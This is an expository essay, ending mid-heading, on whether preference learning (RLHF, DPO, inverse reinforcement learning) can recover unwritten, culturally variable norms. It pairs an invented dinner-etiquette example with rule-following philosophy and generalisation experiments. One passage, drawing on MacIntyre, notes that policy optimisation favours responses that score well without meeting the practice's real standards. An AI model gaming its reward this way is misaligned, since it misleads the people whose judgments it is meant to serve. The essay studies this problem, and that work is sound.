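# Can preference learning from human feedback recover the norms of different cultures?

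## How preference learning works and what it would mean to recover a norm

Preference learning infers a scoring rule for behaviour from people's choices, ratings or actions. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the method seems to suit intuitions that people can easily voice about a case but find hard to turn into a formula.

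People judge one another's conduct by many standards that they can't easily state. Most adults can tell when a colleague has stood too close or turned down an invitation too bluntly, but few could write out the rule. Communities maintain these standards mostly by following them and correcting people who get them wrong, and neighbouring communities often have different ones. Preference learning seems well suited to learning such standards because it uses people's choices instead of stated rules. Whether it can learn them depends on how the method works and what would count as success.

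### The guest example

In an invented example, a host offers a guest more food, and the guest may (A) accept at once, (B) refuse once and then accept the second offer, or (C) keep refusing. Two communities, the Valley and the Coast, rank these responses differently. Neither represents a real society. In the Valley, hosts always offer at least twice. A guest who accepts the first offer looks greedy, while one who keeps refusing looks only a little stiff, so people there rank the responses B, C, A. On the Coast, people take an offer at face value. Accepting at once pleases the host, refusing and then accepting seems coy, and continuing to refuse seems like a criticism of the cooking, so people there rank the responses A, B, C.

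Now suppose someone tells a chatbot that their host has just offered them a second helping, that they would love one, and asks what to do. The chatbot can recommend A, B or C. The message contains no clue to where the dinner is taking place.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Much of the later work follows the method OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but the paper is still a good guide to the steps because it reports who did what and how often.

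The process starts with prompts, the messages the model must respond to. OpenAI took most of them from customers who were trying out an earlier version of the model, and its raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowd workers) wrote the rest. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. Raters wrote full answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, the underlying language model, to imitate them. Engineers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

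The fine-tuned model then generates several candidate responses to each prompt in another set, about 33,000 in this case. Raters ranked between four and nine candidates at a time. A ranking of $K$ candidates contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four candidates yield six and nine yield thirty-six. Raters in an earlier experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), picked one response out of four, and they too could judge only what the model had produced.

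Raters work with guidance from the developer. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. It gave them written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. After this screening and instruction, the raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. When several raters judge the same output, the developer also has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Coyne treats this aggregation as a separate step.

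The comparisons next go into a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a number that should track how good people would judge it. The team took the fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Connecting such numbers to choices requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows (with slight changes of notation):

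$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_1)}{\exp(s_1) + \exp(s_2)} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two candidate responses, and the function $r(x,y)$ gives the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, so $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$. $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance.

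Nobody observes the scores, so training has to find scores that make the recorded choices likely. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of comparisons. In each one, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other response (the loser). $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights, $r_\phi$ for the scores it gives with those weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the collection, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. Suppose a Valley rater chooses the answer that recommends B over the one that recommends A. If the reward model currently scores B one point higher, it gives this choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores B one point lower, the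 loss is 1.31, and training shifts the weights to raise B's score relative to A's. If 88 percent of Valley raters choose B over A, the average loss for that pair is lowest when B leads by about two points.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no prediction. This is the mildest case of underdetermination, where the same data fit several incompatible norms or rewards. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

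Some newer reward models are language models that write their assessments as text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these generative reward models from the classifier-based kind just described. A generative reward model either writes out a score according to stated criteria or compares the candidates in words before giving a verdict.

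In the last stage the developer trains the assistant itself, which specialists at this point call the policy: a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

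The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, draws a response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the first term is the average score of those responses. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of response that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. OpenAI optimised a version of this objective with proximal policy optimisation, and developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons.

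In the guest example, suppose the reference policy recommends A, B and C equally often, and a reward model fitted to Valley comparisons scores them 0, 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy recommends B 67 percent of the time, C 24 percent and A 9 percent. Halving $\beta$ raises B to 87 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues say that such training fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. They do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

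### Direct preference optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, which has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a reward, namely $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and nothing else unknown:

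$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where each started, and the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly have the most influence. The developer no longer needs to sample new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the formula still penalizes drifting, through the reference policy. DPO also uses the same data and Bradley-Terry assumption as ordinary RLHF, so any limits these place on learning a norm apply to both methods.

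Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses records of what people do, rather than comparisons, and searches for the reward that would explain their behaviour. The analyst describes the situation as a set of states (the host has offered once, the guest has refused once), the actions open in each state, and what each action leads to. The analyst also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. A common assumption is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward it leads to, which for two actions gives the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. Recordings of Valley dinners would show hungry guests refusing the first offer and accepting the second. A reward for food alone cannot explain the refusal, because accepting at once brings the food sooner, so the algorithm has to assign some value to the refusal itself. Unlike supervised fine-tuning,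 which copies the demonstrated response, IRL produces a score that can also rank actions nobody took.

### Written specifications and AI feedback

Developers now combine human comparisons with long written accounts of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Willison's *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* (2024) described the first edition as a set of guidelines for the RLHF process that might later be used to train models directly. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company now trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it with a suite of scenarios. OpenAI leaves the training recipe out of the text, explaining that different aspects of behaviour often need different techniques. Many examples in the Model Spec pair a compliant response with a violation, much like the pairs that raters compare, except that OpenAI's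 staff have already chosen the better response.

Anthropic has a model apply a document of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude's Constitution* describes two phases of training. In the first, the model learned to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles. In the second, it was trained by reinforcement learning on comparisons made by an AI system that consulted the principles, whereas ordinary RLHF uses comparisons made by human raters. Using an AI system in place of the raters is called AI feedback. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which announced a rewritten document in January 2026, its model Claude now uses the text to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

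Human raters still take part in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the training that follows pretraining as aimed at the values in the constitution, and lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that could cover both human and machine choices. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's announcement gives the share of comparisons made by humans. A released model's behaviour therefore reflects its pretraining text, the raters, the written document, and another model's reading of that document.

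A written specification also depends on unstated norms. OpenAI cites a rule that the assistant should follow norms of politeness but stop short of white lies. To apply it, a model needs some understanding of what counts as polite in a particular group. For example, a hungry Valley guest who says "no, thank you, I couldn't" is being polite by local standards but may also be telling a white lie.

### Norms, habits, preferences and values

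A norm is a standard by which a community treats conduct as correct or incorrect. When someone breaches it, others think she has done something wrong and may sanction her. A sanction is any response that discourages or encourages conduct, such as a frown, silence, exclusion or praise. Several social theories define norms by such expectations and sanctions. A habit, by contrast, is only a regularity in behavior. If nearly everyone in the Valley finishes dinner with tea, a guest who asks for coffee may surprise the others, but nobody thinks the worse of her.

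A personal preference belongs to one person and can conflict with the norm. A Valley guest may find repeated offers tedious and wish she could just say yes, but still refuse the first helping because guests are expected to. Broad values such as hospitality are too general to specify the norm. People in the Valley and on the Coast both prize hospitality, but they differ over how a guest with an empty plate should respond to an offer of food.

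These things can look much alike in a record of behaviour, which might show that Valley guests refuse the first helping and that they drink tea. In a record of comparisons, much depends on the question that the rater answered. The impatient guest, working as a rater, might choose A if the form reads "which response do you prefer?" and B if it reads "which response would people here find proper?" Coyne analyses this ambiguity by distinguishing three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to examine, as when the form asks "Which best fits company policy?" They may supply evidence, either about a plain fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own over how the system should behave, as members of a representative sample. Recovering a norm requires evidence about a community. Coyne says raters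 can provide it either by being good at detecting what the community thinks or by forming a representative pool of its members who each report a personal view.

A practice-embedded norm is one that a community maintains mainly through what its members do and correct, and that they put only partly into words. The rules of chess and tax codes, by contrast, exist largely in writing. No etiquette book in the Valley covers second helpings, but a child who holds out her plate too soon gets a nudge under the table. If she asks why, her aunt tells her not to be greedy. That answer leaves out most of what the aunt goes by, such as that one refusal is enough, that brothers and sisters need not refuse at all, and that a guest who has been ill may accept straight away. The aunt would recognise each of these points when a case came up, but she might not list any of them beforehand.

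Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe something similar for a single user in Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution*. They ask the model to respect "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even when spelling out their goals. Their example is a programmer who expects the answer in the programming language already in use. A practice-embedded norm is also an unstated standard, but it belongs to a whole community, whose members hold one another to it.

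A norm is culturally variable when communities judge the same conduct in the same kind of situation differently. The Valley and the Coast, for example, judge an immediate yes differently. Not every unwritten norm varies this way, since both communities would disapprove of a guest who stole the spoons.

### Three tests of recovery

A claim that preference learning has recovered a norm can mean several things, and three increasingly demanding tests distinguish them.

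In the matching test, which concerns familiar kinds of verdicts, the examiner collects comparisons from members of the community, keeps some of them out of training, and checks whether the system ranks those responses as the members did. For the Valley, it should put B above C and C above A. Because members disagree among themselves, a fair ceiling for the system's agreement with them is the rate at which they agree with one another. With two communities, the system has to match each one separately, so the prompt or another input must indicate which community's norms apply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* contains an early warning about what passing such a test shows. If the same pool of people both trains and grades a model, a good grade shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cared about in the first place.

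The new-case test uses situations that the training data did not cover but on which members would still largely agree. For example, should a guest in the Valley refuse once if the host offers a lift home instead of food, if the larder is visibly almost empty, or if the guest is four years old? A system might pass the matching test by giving high scores to any answer that contains a polite refusal followed by thanks. It would then advise even a four-year-old to refuse food. The correct answer is what members of the community would say about the new case, so the examiner has to ask them or watch what they do.

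The separation test is whether the system can distinguish the community's norms from its habits and from its members' personal preferences. In the Valley, an immediate yes and a request for coffee are both unusual, and a reward model may give both a low score. Because a single score does not show why a response lost points, the examiner also needs to test the system's predictions. It should predict that the aunt would disapprove of the immediate yes but not of the request for coffee. The examiner can also change the facts. If everyone in the Valley switched to coffee next year, the tea habit would end without anyone having done wrong. If one impatient family began accepting at the first offer, a system that had recovered the norm would predict that their neighbours would gossip about them.

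## Philosophical arguments about rules and norms implicit in practice

The new-case test assumes that a community's past verdicts point to a correct answer in situations nobody has judged yet. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned that assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, sections 185–242). He took many of his examples from arithmetic, where everyone feels sure of the answer. Later philosophers extended the argument to all kinds of norms, including those people maintain in practice but never write down.

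### The pupil who goes wrong at 1000

In section 185 a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series. When told to "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. The examples he had seen fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on". Showing him those examples again doesn't help, because they also fit his rule. Telling him to do the same thing at every step doesn't help either, because he and the teacher disagree about what counts as the same.

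In section 201, Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. No rule could determine what to do, because someone could interpret the rule to fit any course of action. He blamed the paradox on the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He argued that people can also grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in what they call following or breaking the rule in each case. He concluded that following a rule is a practice, and that a person who thinks she is following a rule may be wrong.

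Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, which *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) restates, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

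By that standard she should have answered 5. *Going on as one ought* separates two things she is confident of when she answers: that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that 125 fits what she meant by "plus". The sceptic accepts that the sum is 125 but asks what in her past makes the claim about meaning true.

Her record is compatible with both plus and quus, because they agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. For every whole number $n$ there is also a function that adds as usual when both numbers are below 57 and gives $n$ otherwise, so her record is compatible with every possible answer to 68 + 57. More practice would only move the point at which the functions start to differ. If she had worked through every sum of numbers below a million, there would still be functions that match addition on all those sums and differ from it beyond them.

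Real social norms often have exceptions like the one in quus, which most people would dismiss as contrived. The Valley's rule is to refuse once, unless the guest has been ill or is eating with her brothers and sisters. To someone who had only watched healthy guests among strangers, that rule would look as arbitrary as quus. A learner with the same evidence that always preferred the simplest rule would wrongly advise a guest who had been ill to refuse. Suppose five yes-or-no facts bear on whether a guest may accept at once: whether she has been ill, is a child, is a relative, can see that the larder is almost empty, and is being offered food or something else. These facts combine into 32 kinds of situation. If raters have judged 20 of them, the other 12 leave $2^{12}$, or 4,096, rules that fit all their judgments so far.

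This argument applies to the new-case test but not to the matching test, as long as the matching test's held-out comparisons cover the same kinds of situation as the training data. All 4,096 rules agree on those situations.

Kripke objected that we can't settle what the person meant by saying she was disposed all along to answer 125. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition leaves open what someone ought to say. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the same argument to language models. Training gives a model a probability for each next word in any context it can take in, which works like a disposition covering cases that never came up. But nothing about these probabilities guarantees that they extend correctly beyond the training data. The same is true of a reward model's scores. It can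 score any response, including advice to a four-year-old Valley guest, but the Valley's members might score that advice quite differently.

### Can a whole community be wrong?

Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, conceded that nothing about a person considered alone settles what she means, so he appealed to her community. Its members say that a child has learned to add once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her if she says that 68 + 57 is 5. On this view, an answer is correct if the community would not correct it.

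Raters' verdicts are a sample of a community's corrections, so this seems to suit preference learning. But Barman and colleagues point out that other people keep correcting a speaker for as long as she talks to them, while a benchmark tests a model against a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. They add that the practice determines which continuation counts as correct but does not show what kind of ability would produce it.

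A familiar objection is that a community could then never be wrong. If the right answer is whatever its members accept, and they all come to accept 5, then 5 is right. Kripke replied that he was describing when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, not defining the sum as the answer most people give. Many critics doubt that he can do the first without committing himself to the second.

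The objection is powerful for arithmetic but has less force for table manners, since it would be strange to say that everybody in the Valley has always been mistaken about what is greedy in the Valley. Still, a whole dinner party can misjudge a case by its own standard. Everyone at the table may frown at a guest who accepts at once because they don't know she has just left hospital, and they would withdraw their disapproval if they knew. An examiner who scores the new-case test against members' verdicts therefore has to check that the members knew the relevant facts.

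A lasting change is harder to classify. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, imagines a community that overnight begins to use "water" for tea as well when its members are in restaurants. Two observers may disagree about whether the members now all go wrong by their own standards or have moved to a new concept. Kiesselbach thinks there is little point in arguing about this unless the new usage contains an inconsistency that both observers recognise. Likewise, if every Valley guest began accepting at the first offer and nobody frowned, verdicts collected afterwards would not reveal whether the norm had lapsed or everyone had grown lax about it. This limits the separation test for human observers as much as for machines.

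### Brandom's case against rules and regularities

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that a norm cannot ultimately consist in written rules or in records of behaviour. These are the two things a developer can give a learner.

Brandom uses a regress argument against "regulism", his name for the view that explicit rules underlie all norms. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If correctness always came from an explicit rule, then applying that rule would require another rule, and so on without end. For example, the Valley might write down "refuse the first offer". A host then tilts the dish towards a guest without speaking, and someone has to decide whether that is an offer. A further rule might say that tilting the dish is an offer when the host also looks at the guest, but then someone has to judge what counts as looking at her. At some point people must simply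 act correctly without consulting anything. As Kiesselbach explains, Brandom concludes from the failure of regulism that some correctness must be implicit in practice.

The regress explains why a written specification depends on unstated norms, as OpenAI's rule about politeness and white lies does. It does not show that such documents are useless, because Brandom's argument is compatible with a long rulebook, provided that something other than rules supports the rulebook.

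Brandom rejects the obvious alternative, which he calls "regularism" and which identifies a norm with a pattern in what people do. His objection is the gerrymandering problem. A finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many patterns, so an analyst can choose one that makes any given act count as normal. Suppose an observer records 100 Valley dinners, and the guest refuses the first helping at 97 of them and accepts it at three. The three acceptances are mistakes under the pattern "guests refuse the first helping", but not under the pattern "guests refuse the first helping, except at those three dinners", which fits the record better.

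A statistician would reasonably say that the longer pattern overfits and should be penalised for its complexity, but the penalty can't show which of the three guests did something wrong. Two may have been rude and the other ill, yet the penalty treats all three as noise. Similarly, when 88 percent of raters choose B over A, the Bradley-Terry model attributes the other 12 percent to chance, whether those raters misread the question, disliked the norm or noticed a relevant exception. Gerrymandering bears most directly on the separation test, because nobody can tell a norm from a habit without knowing which departures are mistakes.

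### When a sanction is itself a mistake

Brandom proposes that norms are implicit in how members of a practice assess one another. Kiesselbach describes these assessments as practical attitudes, meaning dispositions to respond to what others do, which an observer could describe without using words such as "correct". In Brandom's stories about how a practice might develop, members begin by hurting or rewarding one another, their sanctions become more symbolic, and eventually they assess one another's assessments too.

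People need to assess one another's assessments because a sanction can be wrong. A Valley grandmother may scold a guest for accepting at once when the guest has been ill, and the rest of the table may tell her off. A system that took her scolding as a label would learn the opposite of the norm in that case. Developers could ask other members whether the reproach was fair, which would surely improve the data, but those judgments can be wrong too. Brandom therefore refuses to define norms by the sanctions people actually impose or by any regularity in them. He argues that norms depend on which assessments are proper, and that people can say which are proper only from inside a practice of assessing.

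Critics find this circular. Kiesselbach cites Gideon Rosen, who compared it to explaining what makes a painting a real Vermeer by saying that people are right to call it one. Kiesselbach accepts that there is a circle but argues that it is part of the practice and does not harm the explanation. He compares it to money. A dollar note has value because many people will exchange goods for it, and their willingness to do so makes each of them right to value it. One person can still misjudge what something is worth, for example by valuing a new Rolls-Royce at 1,000 dollars. People adjust what they are willing to trade in response to each other until prices settle. Someone who announces that a note is worth one loaf of bread takes part in this process, because traders who think it is worth two will hurry to deal with her.

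Claims about correctness work in the same way, according to Kiesselbach. Anyone who calls a reproach unfair, including a theorist, is joining in the correcting. He admits that this changes the project from deriving norms from norm-free facts to describing what people do when they call things correct. The defence is fairly convincing for norms like the Valley's, where general agreement plausibly does make the conduct correct. It helps less with a learner that must still infer from limited data where people's attitudes have settled.

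Kiesselbach also imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle on and around the Earth over a long period. The Martian could predict what people would say about the meanings of their words. He thinks it would still not know those meanings in one important sense, because it could not take part in the practices in which people accept one another's authority over how to speak. The three tests of recovery require only predictions, so the Martian could pass them all. If Kiesselbach is right, the Martian would still lack the standing in the community that no number of comparisons could provide.

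A chatbot can give good advice about second helpings without such standing, though it may acquire some. If guests start to trust a chatbot about what is polite, and hosts adjust to their guests, the chatbot gains a little of the authority that Kiesselbach requires of a speaker, even if its advice was inaccurate at first.

### Understanding a practice from within

Peter Winch applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the study of societies in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that people follow a rule only where it makes sense to say that someone has made a mistake, and that an observer has to start from the participants' own concepts to recognize those mistakes. An observer without the Valley's idea of greed could count refusals for years and still have no reason to treat accepting at once differently from asking for coffee.

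Winch wrote that understanding Chinese is different from knowing how probable the various Chinese words are, and that a person could know the probabilities without realising that they belonged to a language. His example relies on a wide gap between knowing the statistics and being able to talk. Language models, which learn to predict words, have closed much of that gap.

Winch's argument still counts against the separation test for systems that learn from behaviour alone, such as an IRL algorithm given only recordings of dinners. It has less force against a language model, because the model's training text is full of people calling one another greedy, stiff or coy. How much this helps with a particular community depends on how much of its members' talk about conduct is in that text.

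Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a reason to doubt that raters can judge practices they have not taken part in. He imagines an adult who persuades a clever child to play chess by offering sweets, with extra sweets for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time the child may come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, and then cheating would defeat the purpose of playing. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to the practice. He holds that people can recognise them only by taking part, so those without that experience are not competent to judge them.

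If he is right, comparisons made by outsiders are poor evidence of a practice's standards, and a reward model could pass a matching test by reproducing the judgements of the wrong people. Developers can recruit raters from inside a practice, but a pool as small as OpenAI's for InstructGPT will cover few practices. The story of the sweets also applies to training the policy. Optimisation rewards only a high score, so training will favour responses that score well even when they do not meet the practice's standards. Such failures would tend to appear in the new-case test, on responses unlike those the raters compared.

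MacIntyre was thinking of demanding activities such as chess, farming and physics. Accepting a second helping takes much less apprenticeship, and a visitor from the Coast might judge it competently after a month of Valley dinners.

### How finite learners manage

Everyone who learns a norm learns it from a finite amount of correction, and the people who teach it never saw a complete list of cases either. Wittgenstein makes this point in section 208 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he says he would teach a word like "same" through examples and practice, and that in doing so he would convey no less than he knew himself.

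People must learn the particular norms of their community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* reports that every culture appears to have norms, but their content varies. A baby born in the Valley and adopted on the Coast would presumably grow up saying yes to second helpings. Researchers disagree about what people are born with that helps them learn norms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts nativists, who think people have an innate psychology for norms, with radical empiricists, who think general associative and reinforcement learning is enough.

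If the empiricists are right that learners need no specialised abilities to acquire norms from ordinary feedback, a machine might be able to learn them from similar feedback. But if children succeed because they already expect certain kinds of rule, as the nativists claim, a reward model fitted to the same corrections might generalise differently.

Children also get better feedback than a reward model does. An aunt nudges her niece at dinner for something the niece has just done, and the niece can ask why. Later the niece corrects her younger brother and sees whether the others back her up. A pairwise comparison preserves very little of this.

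People take "plus" to mean addition rather than quus because they share an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Nearly everyone who learns "add 2" writes 1002 after 1000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, the general lesson of the rule-following argument is that the facts on which meaning rests are compatible with any meaning until someone specifies the principle that connects the two. In reward modelling, that principle comes from the network, its earlier training and the loss function, all of which engineers chose for reasons unrelated to the Valley. Together, these select one scoring function from the many that fit the comparisons.

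The new-case test measures only whether a system continues a practice as its members would, so a system with a suitable bias can pass whether or not anything justifies that bias. An engineer can therefore accept the sceptic's point that a shared bias explains why people agree but does not justify their answers. The remaining question, how closely a model's biases match those of the people it learns from, is empirical.

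Barman and colleagues consider another reply, from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies what a learner can settle as its evidence keeps growing. A learner can handle a universal claim, such as "healthy guests always refuse the first offer", by assuming it is true and switching to false if it meets a counterexample, so it changes its mind at most once. Barman and colleagues object that this works only if the words keep the same meaning as cases accumulate, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

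### A Kripkean test of language models

Barman and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on arithmetic and geometry, where nobody doubts what the correct extension of a rule is. They tested no social norms. In one set of experiments, they trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

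| Training method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Added numerical features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Labels for digit columns | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

With plain text, the model failed completely on numbers longer than those it had trained on. Column labels mark which digits line up, as writing one number under another does, but they include no instructions for carrying. They still raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to about a third. Barman and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the inductive bias that the labels supply. This supports the engineer's reply to the sceptic, since a better bias helped the model go further beyond its data, but it also shows how much a poor bias can limit the model.

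Stating the rule helped less than one might expect. In another experiment, the prompt gave the model a complete procedure for adding numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39 percent.

These results loosely resemble Brandom's regress, in that a system can have a rule in words and still fail to apply it. But Brandom's argument is about what makes an application of a rule correct, whereas a model that loses its place in a long sum may only be making a slip, as most people would with 35-digit numbers. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to lose accuracy gradually as the numbers get longer, and they read a sudden collapse as a sign that the system has not learned the rule. They admit that longer numbers also test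 whether a model can represent long numerals at all.

Their work with word problems comes closer to the difference between matching and new cases. They took 214 school problems, such as one in which a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. Each model had to write the general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply it to a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day. Solving the second set of problems directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6 percent and Qwen3-8B 90.2 percent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. With much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent.

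So two systems that look nearly equal on ordinary questions can differ widely in how they extend a rule. The same could be true of two reward models that agree with Valley raters equally often. An examiner could look for a difference by changing one fact about the dinner at a time, but would have no formula or official list of intermediate steps to check the answers against, since even the aunt couldn't write one.

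The models in these experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might well do better. But even a perfect score would not answer Kripke's argument, because a model that added 35-digit numbers without error would still have only a finite record of success. The new tests are finite samples, like the benchmarks that Barman and colleagues criticise.

### Learning norms as people learn a language

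The alignment researcher Abram Demski takes a more hopeful view in *Learning Normativity*, a post that sets out a research agenda. Children learn to speak correctly although no source of evidence is fully reliable. The people around them make mistakes, native speakers can't state all the rules of their grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions. People are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, but their judgments are also fallible. Each of these sources provides a lot of information about correct usage, but Demski argues that correct usage could still differ from any of them. On this view, a community's behaviour and its approval are evidence of a norm but don't define it.

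Language models have since strengthened the comparison. Barman and colleagues grant that these models have become broadly fluent, and the models learned from finite text without a complete grammar to follow. Grammar is largely a practice-embedded norm, so Kripke's argument cannot show that finite evidence is never enough in practice. But grammar is an unusually easy case because every sentence in the training text is an example of it, whereas few sentences record behavior such as how someone accepted a second helping.

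Demski proposes that the learner reinterpret feedback as it learns. For example, it might discover that one person's judgments are less reliable just before lunch. It should also consider several meanings for each judgment, since people who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual and sometimes that it is bad. This ambiguity is central to the separation test, because a Valley rater might call both the immediate yes and the request for coffee "weird".

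If a system has to learn what feedback means, the next question is how it learns to do that, and then how it learns to learn it. Demski, like Brandom, faces a regress, and he proposes using one learner for all the levels, which accepts criticism of its reasoning as well as its answers. He builds it from a quantilizer, a procedure that ranks outputs from a source considered safe and picks at random from the best few percent, so that it never relies completely on its own scoring.

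Jérémy, who reviewed the post for the Alignment Forum with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thinks the regress remains unsolved. In his view, learning to translate feedback into what people really mean restates the difficulty. A learner that revises itself would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners might reach different conclusions about the norms. He notes that Demski offers an agenda of open problems and does not claim to have solved them.

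Jérémy also objects that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres expect different things. A system that surpassed people would do well by many separate standards at once. Manners also lack a single standard, since any one answer to a host would be wrong either in the Valley or on the Coast.

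## Social theories that define norms by expectations and sanctions

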